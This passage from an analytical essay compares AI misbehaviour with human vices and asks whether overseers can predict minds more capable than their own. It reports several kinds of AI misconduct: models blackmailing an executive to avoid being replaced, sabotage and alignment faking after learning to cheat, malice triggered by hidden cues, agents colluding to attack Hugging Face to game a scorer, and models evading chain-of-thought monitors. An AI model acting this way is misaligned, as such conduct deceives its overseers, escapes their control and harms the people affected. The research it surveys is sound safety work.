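Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect from more mundane material in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. On 44 test prompts, the models trained on each set of bad advice gave malicious answers well outside its subject. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd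 advice.

To find what had changed inside the model, Wang's group used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, which researchers can label by looking at the texts that activate them most. Out of 2.1 million features, the group identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misconduct and named the most powerful one "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the malicious models suppressed their misconduct. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

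A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that training on bad advice shifts it towards characters who would give such advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these characters. They found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. These included recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The villainous character seems to come from human writing, but something in the format or the machine-made wording brings it out, and nobody has yet identified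 what.

People who know stories about villains will recognise the result. It is less familiar from real life, where few bad mechanics want to rob a bank and giving careless advice about brakes doesn't turn a person into a tyrant.

Wang's group also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code. But such training can leave some of the malicious behaviour in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed the standard tests but still gave malicious answers when slightly altered questions contained cues related to code.

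Mixing good and bad examples had the same result. After training on a mixture that was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When asked to format its answers as Python strings, which hold text inside a computer program, it gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, 20% of them poisonous, and made every poisonous recipe a fish dish. The model then gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

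Mischel's aggressive child also misbehaved only under certain conditions, but a teacher could usually make sense of those conditions. No auditor would think to check whether a bookkeeper becomes dishonest when someone mentions fish. Dubiński's group knew to check for the fish trigger only because they had introduced it themselves.

### Cheating and blackmail

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted, as the boat-racing program did by driving in circles. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers experiments in which models that learned small, harmless cheats then found new cheats in other tasks and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly.

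In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct. When they asked it to work on software for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well behaved in about half of its responses. Ordinary safety training improved its conduct in conversation much more than its conduct when working on tasks by itself.

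They also found an odd remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This makes some human sense, because someone who bluffs at poker doesn't become a liar at home. But Dubiński's group found that a statement worded like the permission could later set off misconduct even if it meant the opposite, whereas a person allowed to bluff at poker would not start lying on hearing that bluffing was forbidden.

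The evidence is mixed on how far cheating spreads to other misbehavior. Wang's group trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad malice. Deception and sabotage of oversight are still the failures that overseers would worry about most.

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a simulation involving 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for an invented firm and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%. Telling a model not to do such things reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

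Blackmailing someone to keep one's position is a familiar human crime. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and the models may have treated it as fiction with an obvious next step. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. If the model behaved better because it thought it was being watched, that is also familiar human behavior.

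### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records, and the main report that resulted is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

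About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although an observer would naturally guess that they wanted to steal the answers. According to METR, they could already work out the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

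Any teacher would recognise the agents' wish to pass without doing the work, but the lengths they went to are much stranger. A student who cheats usually wants a degree or a job, and would be unlikely to commit a serious crime with 700 strangers to pass one test. Nobody has identified anything the agents stood to gain beyond the pass. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and they joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside what they had been asked to do. Someone who knew only about greed would have expected them to weigh the gain against the consequences. Reward hacking makes their behaviour less surprising, because training had rewarded high scores and the agents had no honest way to get one.

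METR's finding about motive is fairly good evidence, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents. Each record was so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. They inferred the motive mostly from what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published account, although METR says the account notes any omission important to its conclusions.

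### Failures without a motive

Some failures have no motive to understand. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how much of the error that AI makes is consistent and how much is erratic. They ran each question at least 30 times on the same model and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats from run to run (such as always choosing the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes between runs. The model's *error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no pattern.

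Incoherence is easy to misread, because a high score can mean that a model is usually right and that its rare failures are accidents. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p × (1 − p), so its incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is p. A model that fails one run in ten is therefore 90% incoherent, while one that fails nine runs in ten is 10% incoherent.

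Hägele's group tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took. Among runs on the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the results on the hardest were noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question made the errors more consistent, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

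They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. An overseer could forecast how often such accidents happen, as an insurer does, without being able to predict which run will go wrong. This kind of failure is also not especially alien. They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked various humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only opinions, but the argument for human-derived minds relies on people's opinions of other people.

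The results are weaker evidence about deliberate misconduct. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually doesn't know the answer, and its mistake doesn't show what it would do with power. Hägele's group believe the rewards in their tasks were properly specified, and they worry that when rewards are badly specified, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had badly specified rewards, and hundreds of them failed in the same direction.

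### Which failures look human

| Failure | What people would recognise | What they would not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blackmail | Fear of losing one's place | That rival companies' models would do it at similar rates |
| Sabotage after learning to cheat | A slide from small dishonesty to large | That permission to cheat would mostly prevent it |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Cheats conspiring to pass an exam | A serious crime for a pass that brings nothing else |
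| Malice after training on bad advice | The villain of a story | That wrong advice about cars would bring it out |
| Erratic errors on long tasks | Tiredness or carelessness | Large differences between runs that start from the same question |
| Malice that depends on a cue | Very little | That the cue would be fishing or a text format |

The models' misbehavior looks human much more often than its triggers do. In 2020, someone with only a list of human vices could have given AI companies good advice to watch for cheating, blackmail, cover-ups and a wish for control, but could not have told them when to expect any of these. That is a serious gap, because familiarity with a vice helps people anticipate it mainly when they also know its triggers, as an auditor knows that gambling debts can lead to fraud.

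The table probably makes AI look more human than it is. Wang's group counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A test like this can find only wrongdoing that people already have names for. If a model had a strange fault that harmed nobody in the laboratory, graders using this definition would give it a good score.

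However, AI failures are becoming familiar too. Reward hacking has a known cause, a typical trigger (a task that is hard or impossible to do honestly) and a predictable result, so engineers can plan for it much as shopkeepers plan for theft. The fifth premise is therefore now too strong, though people have had about a decade to learn about reward hacking, compared with thousands of years for greed.

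### Does safety need human-like motives?

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerate both how alien trained AI is and how much that matters. He wrote his reply in 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, and says he was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith begins with the training data. Natural selection couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because no early human had the concept. A language model, however, first trains on an enormous amount of human writing, so it has to understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" before anyone rewards it for particular behaviour. Training can then attach the model's motives to concepts it already has. Carlsmith accepts that understanding honesty doesn't make a model honest, but it makes honesty easier to aim for. The villains that Vetter's group traced to web stories support his view that the concepts are human,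 but they also show that the same writing supplies bad characters along with good ones.

He also accuses pessimists of counting the evidence selectively. If an AI that threatens a user is evidence that alignment is hard, then millions of uneventful conversations should be evidence that it is easier. He thinks most misbehaviour so far has served goals people can understand, such as finishing a task, staying in operation or playing a recognisable character. The later Hugging Face attack largely fits this description, since the agents were trying to pass. The fishing-trip result fits badly, because no goal explains why the malice, though recognisable, comes and goes.

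Carlsmith's second argument would matter even if AI motives were thoroughly strange. Slightly wrong values are most dangerous in an AI that pursues its goals without limit, and he instead wants one that follows instructions and refuses to take power when it could. Like a person's refusal to lie, this refusal concerns the act itself and needn't rest on sharing human hopes for the distant future. It only has to hold up in the dangerous situations that actually arise. He compares this to image-recognition software, which makes bizarre mistakes on pictures altered to fool it but still works well enough to be useful.

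This is a good answer to the claim that strange motives must lead to disaster. It is a weaker reason for confidence in any particular AI, and Carlsmith mostly agrees. He writes that less human-like motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new conditions. He also thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AI with strange drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous", although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. The 700 agents are a bad sign for his approach in particular, because they could have refused an act they recognised as outside their task, but didn't.

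### Looking inside

Nobody has known a new AI model for long, but engineers can examine it in ways that no employer can examine an employee. They can copy it, rerun it from the same starting point, retrain it and record everything that happens inside it. This helps them predict how one particular mind will behave, which is the kind of prediction that familiarity with human vices helps with least.

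Repeated testing can put a limit on how often a model is likely to fail, which no one could learn about a job candidate. If a model commits some act in none of 3,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about one run in a thousand under the same conditions (the usual shortcut is 3 divided by the number of runs). But the result covers only the conditions tested. A model trained on poisoned fish recipes could misbehave only when the sea comes up, and so pass 3,000 tests that never mention it. Even under the tested conditions, a company that runs the model a million times a day might see up to about a thousand failures daily.

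Examining models' internal activity might fill some of these gaps. Wang's group could tell misaligned models from aligned ones by the toxic-persona feature, sometimes before the misalignment showed in the models' answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. If that result holds up, it would be the kind of forecast that Betley's experts failed to make.

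The tools are still crude, though. Vetter's group read descriptions of features and chose about 30 promising ones in each of four models, but only 20% of these made a model misbehave when strengthened. That was far better than choosing at random, though a feature's description usually predicted its effect poorly.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to find the concepts that a model is in a position to talk about. Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) that their tool measures how each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee's group compare the concepts it finds to the brain's global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory is the small part of brain activity that becomes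 available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, describe these concepts in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) as lying in a band of the model's middle layers.

An overseer with such a tool might notice that a model had deception in mind before it wrote anything. This would be a great advantage over human observers, who detect lies little better than chance. But if the comparison with the brain is right, most of the model's processing is automatic and happens outside the workspace, so the tool would miss any misconduct that began there. That could well include whatever makes a model malicious when fishing is mentioned.

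Companies most often inspect a reasoning model in a simpler way, by using other AI systems to read its written thinking, its *chain of thought*, for signs of trouble. METR relied heavily on such text for its account of the agents' goals. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026, it acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade the monitors in tests, mostly when researchers had told them to try. It had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and said that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules.

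Astra may therefore behave better than the older model while giving its overseers less warning if it misbehaves. Part of the concern is its looped Transformer design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main fear was the precedent, because they expect other companies to take the method further until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

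Legibility by inspection therefore depends on commercial decisions. A company can lose some of it by choosing a faster design, whereas new products don't make people less familiar with greed. An upload could also be inspected, as well as having familiar vices, so it would offer both kinds of legibility. A child born from a selected embryo would offer only the familiar kind, since nobody could ethically copy or rerun her.

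### Deals with AI systems

Some researchers think that people could bargain with AI too. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and go to court. Without such rights, they argue, people and AI systems with different goals would each have reason to strike first. With them, both sides would gain more from years of small trades than from a fight. In 2025, Julian Stastny and colleagues considered a narrower deal, in which an AI with bad aims, but too little power to get its way by force, would admit those aims or do honest work in exchange for a later reward. Such an AI might accept because it expects its makers to replace it soon and would otherwise get nothing.

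The deal would work only if the AI wanted something that people could safely give. In the blackmail simulation, the model apparently wanted to keep its position, which a company could partly grant by storing the model and promising not to delete it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test. A pass would be easy to give, but a company that gave passes in return for good behaviour would no longer know what its models could do.

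The AI would also have to believe the offer. Companies test their models in invented situations, as Lynch's group did with a fictional executive's affair. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that any generous offer is another test.

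## Can a mind be predicted by one less intelligent?

An AI that suspects it is being tested tries to outguess its testers. A human-derived mind could do the same, and the more intelligent it was, the more often it would guess right. If a person became far more intelligent but still wanted exactly what she wanted before, her old friends might know her aims as well as ever and have no idea what she would do next. Whether her motives would survive such a change is a separate question.

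### A character smarter than the author

Vinge ran into this problem as a storyteller. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence (Vinge 2005). A human author can write such a character because it is no cleverer than the author. Vinge later recalled that when he tried a similar story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write it. Authors can spend a month on a remark that a character makes in a second, and can arrange the plot so that her guesses turn out right, but they can't give her an idea they have never had.

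Other science-fiction writers had the same trouble with the future in general. Vinge wrote in 1993 that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they couldn't imagine.

Vinge distinguished two sorts of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind thinks as people do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. A "strongly" superhuman mind would also think better, and he doubted that speed could make up the difference. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

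An upload on fast hardware would at first be weakly superhuman, meaning that it would think faster than people but no better. Its overseers could follow any single step of its reasoning if they had time. But if it ran a million times faster than a human brain, they would have about half a minute to anticipate a year of its planning. An enhancement that improved the quality of its thought would make prediction harder, since they might not understand a plan even after someone explained it.

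### What the limit rules out

*Vingean unpredictability* is the limit on how well one can predict the particular moves of a more capable mind. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict all of them.

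This argument is sound but rules out less than it seems to. A weaker player might still predict most of the moves. The argument also covers only choices that depend on ability. Arbital points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A mind with a bank account and an internet connection would not be confined in this way.

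Unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer that imitates Kasparov by choosing moves at random, weighted by the odds that Yudkowsky, a much weaker player, would give to each of Kasparov's options. He would find the computer as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would play far worse. One reader replied that a completely random opponent is also full of surprises, and that each surprise makes you surer of winning. If an enhanced person did something that looked senseless, her overseers would have to decide whether she understood something they didn't or the enhancement had damaged her.

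### Predicting the result

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky also asks what he could mean by believing that Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell their play apart, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief is about how the game will end. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but before they set off he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where they are starting from, only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

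Chess players can put a number on this kind of confidence. Under the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the gap between the two ratings, and E is the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. The stronger player expects 0.76 with a 200-point gap, about 0.91 with a 400-point gap, and about 0.99 with an 800-point gap. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, the program Stockfish 8 was rated 3378. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history, peaked at 2882, so the formula predicts that he would score about one point in every twenty games against it. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs.

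If an observer could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion. But with an 800-point gap, the same observer could name the winner almost every time.

The formula works because ratings summarise many past games. The first greatly enhanced person would have no rating, so her opponents would have to estimate the gap in ability from very little evidence.

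### Can weaker players predict stronger ones?

Chess also offers a direct test of how much a weaker mind can foresee. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network called Maia to predict the move a person would make rather than find the best one. They built nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from the website Lichess between players in one narrow rating band, from 1100 to 1900. They then tested every version on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with under thirty seconds left. A prediction counted only if it matched the exact move.

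| Program | How it learned to play | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | Rules from human experts, plus search | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Games against itself | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | Games of players rated about 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1900 | Games of players rated about 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

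The lowest accuracy for any version of Maia in any rating band was 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. So the version trained on 1100-rated players must have predicted at least 46% of 1900-rated players' moves, at most seven percentage points below the version trained on 1900-rated players. By the Elo formula, 1100-rated players would score only about one point in a hundred games against 1900-rated players, yet a model trained only on the weaker players' games predicted nearly half of the stronger players' moves exactly.

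The group also compared the programs' moves with one another. The 1100 version of Maia picked the same move as the depth-15 Stockfish in 42% of positions, and the 1900 version did so in 46%. Training on players rated 800 points higher raised agreement with Stockfish, which could beat all of them, by only four percentage points.

A weak predictor can do this well because better players tend to choose the same moves. Often a position has just one good move, such as recapturing a piece, and even a poor player sees it. Every model predicted better when the best move was much better than the second best, and bad moves were generally harder to predict than good ones. The group trained a separate network to forecast blunders, which they defined as moves that reduced a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. It beat simpler methods, and something like it might help overseers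 predict accidents. Deliberate harm, however, would be a good move from the point of view of the mind that chose it, so overseers trying to predict it are in the same position as the 1100 version.

These numbers offer limited reassurance. Maia 1100 differs from a person rated 1100 because it has absorbed more games than anyone could play, and it avoids many of the blunders individual players make because it picks the most typical move at that level. Players rated 1900 are also far from the top, and the Maia models became less accurate when the group tested them on higher ratings, up to 2500. Most importantly, a player can foresee half of a stronger opponent's moves and still lose, because he expects the recaptures but misses the few moves that decide the game. Overseers could likewise predict 95% of what an enhanced mind did and miss everything they cared about.

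Later work has improved the predictions without changing this picture. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with one model for all levels, trained on games from 2013 to 2023. Its developers also tested whether its predictions changed sensibly as ratings rose, because nine separate models could predict that players would find a move at 1300 but miss it at 1500. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% gain over Maia from modelling how players think, though that is the developers' own comparison.

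### Trusting a mind without knowing its moves

As a mind becomes more capable, its methods become harder to predict, but an observer who knows what it wants can better predict where it will end up. Knowing that the friend meant to reach the airport would be little help in predicting where he would end up if he were a hopeless driver. Khrushchev, Hitler and Saddam misjudged how others would react, so their aims were a poor guide to what happened. A mind that made fewer mistakes would be easier to predict from its aims, which helps the case for human-derived minds because their defenders claim to know what motivates them.

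Deep Blue's programmers relied on this kind of knowledge. The online article *Vingean reflection* recounts that they started the machine without knowing what moves it would make, because they understood how it searched and could conclude that it was "trying to win". Vingean reflection means reasoning about what a mind will achieve when its exact outputs can't be predicted. A chess player reasons this way about her own mind when she decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she must expect those thoughts to be aimed at winning.

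*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the problem for an AI that wants to build a more intelligent successor. The AI has to conclude that whatever the successor does will be acceptable, without listing every action. It could build a successor that acts only after proving that an act is acceptable, but then it has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system can't trust its own proofs in general. The AI can therefore easily vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, but not for one that reasons as strongly as it does. People routinely trust cleverer colleagues without formal proof, so the result is a reason to doubt guarantees about a more intelligent mind, not a reason to rule out trusting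 one. It would apply to an upload deciding whether to upgrade itself as much as to its overseers.

Nobody could read an uploaded brain the way Deep Blue's programmers read their code. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that observers may know a mind's goals either because its designers successfully gave it those goals or because it inherited them from a human template. He advises caution about inheritance, since uploading or later enhancement could corrupt the goals. But he also thinks people underestimate how alike human minds are. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, he writes, but they are close neighbours among all possible minds.

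### Is greed a goal?

Anyone can tell who won a chess game from the final position, and a friend who promises to reach the airport specifies a place and a time. Vices are less specific. An observer who knows that someone is greedy knows that they want more, but not more of what, how soon or at what risk. Ambition is vaguer still. An ambitious upload might want to run the company that owns her, win a Nobel Prize or govern a country. An observer could correctly predict that she would get what she wanted and still know almost nothing about how worried to be.

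Vengeance is easier to predict, at least in its aim. If a brilliant upload is known to hate a former business partner, the partner can expect harm without knowing what form it will take. Paranoia becomes harder to interpret as intelligence grows, because a more intelligent mind may identify threats its observers never thought of.

A prediction also depends on what the person wants besides the stated goal. The passenger assumes that his friend would rather miss the flight than run over a pedestrian. He seldom needs to think about this, because there are only so many ways to drive to an airport. A much more capable mind has many more options, and some of them would achieve the stated goal but violate wishes that nobody had thought to mention. Defenders of human-derived minds can reply that such a mind would probably share most of those wishes. This argument, which relies on human decency, is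 better than the one from familiar vices.

If the goal is precise enough, observers may also be able to foresee some of the means. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that a superintelligent AI advising a paperclip factory would recommend good equipment, cheap metal, large scale and a site near sources of energy, as a management consultant would, but with better execution. This is convincing for paperclips, which engineers have been making cheaply for more than a century. But nobody has comparable experience of a mind far cleverer than everyone else taking control of a government, and the first such plan might be unlike anything in history.

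### Where different motives lead to the same acts

Bostrom's other way of predicting a mind works even if we don't know its final goal. His *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same intermediate ones, such as resources. The argument is stronger for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

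This makes motives less useful as a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of ambitious people would take control of their institution if they had the chance, and 1% of contented people would. An ambitious person is then twenty times as likely to do it as a contented one. If both groups were so capable that taking control was easy and nearly safe, the figures might rise to 90% and 60%. Ambitious people would then be only one and a half times as likely to take control, and an observer who saw a mind gathering power couldn't tell much about its motives.

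A contented mind might behave this way. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about its home planet. It would still have reason to collect resources from far beyond the planet, both to build computers that find better uses for it and to build defences to protect it. The agent might keep doing this forever as expansion became easier. A kind mind and a cruel one could therefore look much alike while they were growing stronger. Their different motives would show mainly in what they did afterwards, when a warning would be of little use.

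Bostrom states several limits to the thesis. It doesn't make an agent's particular acts predictable, since a superintelligence might pursue resources in ways that would never occur to people. Agents whose technology makes expansion hard may find it more trouble than it is worth, and so may those whose rivals already hold everything worth having. He also mainly considers agents that choose whatever best serves their final goals, but people often refuse to do useful things because they find them shameful. A contented accountant could usually steal, and fear isn't the only thing that stops her. If scruples like hers survived enhancement, the 60% in the example would be far too high.

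### Presenting a false motive

Someone who knows what greed looks like can fool an observer who watches for it. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until it collapsed in 2008, turned some investors away, reported steady, unspectacular returns, and seemed hardly to need the money.

A more capable mind could mislead its overseers better, by working out which signs they were checking and making sure they saw the right ones. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers and won every game, but he was drifting into trouble in one until he offered a sacrifice that the machine wrongly accepted. Programs of the time overvalued capturing pieces, and a strong player who knew this could exploit it. A mind could exploit overseers who believed they knew the usual vices in the same way, particularly if it had grown up among people and had the same vices.

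Bostrom gives a reason why a mind might go further and change its goals. If others can see an agent's goals, it may lose good deals unless it seems trustworthy, so it may adopt a goal of keeping its word and let them check. That ability would be useful to an upload. But he also describes an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people while that is the best way to get more digits. Its behaviour would change abruptly if harming people ever produced more. Years of good behaviour would be poor evidence that such a mind was trustworthy, because a trustworthy mind would have behaved the same way.

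The Maia experiments suggest that superior ability alone may not be enough to predict a weaker mind. The chess programs Stockfish and Leela could beat almost any human, but they predicted human moves less accurately than Maia, a network trained on human games. Adding search to Maia, which normally makes a chess program stronger, lowered its accuracy by five to ten percentage points. Understanding weaker minds took a record of how they behave. A trained AI gets such a record from human writing, and a human-derived mind would remember being human.

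People detect lies only slightly better than chance, even when the liar is no more able than they are. But an enhanced adult would have a record of conduct from before the enhancement, when she couldn't outwit everyone around her. Overseers could give that record more weight than anything she did afterwards.

### How large a gap matters

Most of these worries assume a large difference in ability, but people already live with modest differences. John von Neumann's colleagues couldn't keep up with him in mathematics, but they knew that he liked parties, drove badly and favoured a hard line against the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind researchers a step or two beyond him. If a model trained on weak players can predict nearly half the moves of players 800 points stronger, ordinary people should be able to predict much of what such researchers would do, particularly in situations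 that resemble the past.

Chess also shows that a player's habits can be an excellent guide for years and then fail when the player gains most by abandoning them. Before their 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer was rated 125 points above Boris Spassky, which gives an expected score of about 0.67 under the Elo formula. Fischer scored 12.5 out of 21, or 0.60, including one game that he forfeited by not turning up. Almost everyone knew that he opened with his king's pawn, and Spassky had prepared for it. In the sixth game Fischer opened differently and won.

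*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the view that a complicated environment limits how well any mind can predict it, and therefore how much intelligence can achieve. If this view is right, a very clever person's plans would fail more often than a grandmaster's, giving others more chances to stop her. But it would also be harder to predict the outcome from her goal, because her plans could go wrong in ways nobody intended.

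Overseers of an upload could try to keep each gap in intelligence small by saving a copy at every stage of enhancement and asking each copy to predict the next. Smaller gaps do seem to make prediction easier: versions of Maia trained on players rated 200 points apart agreed on 77% to 79% of moves, compared with 65% for versions 800 points apart. But ordinary people would still be less intelligent than the enhanced copies and would have to trust predictions from copies that all had the same person's motives. If that person meant harm, each copy might have a reason to vouch for the next.

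## Does enhancement leave human motives recognisable?

In the chess experiments, the stronger player always wanted to win, but an enhanced person might come to want something new, and her old friends' knowledge of her would then be out of date. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unlikely if enhancement is slow and stops a step or two beyond Einstein, because the brain and its emotions would still be ordinary human ones.

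Yudkowsky and Soares do want to change one trait, though. Scientists cling to pet theories, and the two hope that augmented researchers would notice themselves rationalising, reliably enough that any idea they expected to work would work. This would change the researchers' character as well as their ability. Self-deception contributes to much familiar wrongdoing, including the convenient beliefs about victims that helped ordinary people take part in slavery and genocide. Someone who had stopped fooling herself would probably be safer than most people, but she would also be unlike anyone her overseers had dealt with.

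How strange an enhancement makes someone depends on where she starts. In the 2025 post *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls amplification strong if it adds 30 to 50 IQ points. Adding 30 points takes an average person to 130, a score that about one person in 44 reaches. The same gain takes a scientist from 160 to 190. On the usual bell curve, only about eight people now alive would score that high, though nobody can check the curve so far out. The first enhancement is small and the second is radical, because many people have worked with someone who scores 130 but almost nobody has worked with someone who scores 190.

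### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to learn from rewards. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. By 2005 doctors had reported patients who began gambling ruinously after starting an agonist.

Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, measured how common these disorders were among 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they picked patients at random from those attending scheduled clinic visits. Raters who didn't know which drugs a patient took looked for pathological gambling, compulsive sexual behaviour, compulsive buying and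 binge eating. Among patients on a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of patients not on one. The maker of one of the drugs paid for the study, and the company had no obvious interest in this result.

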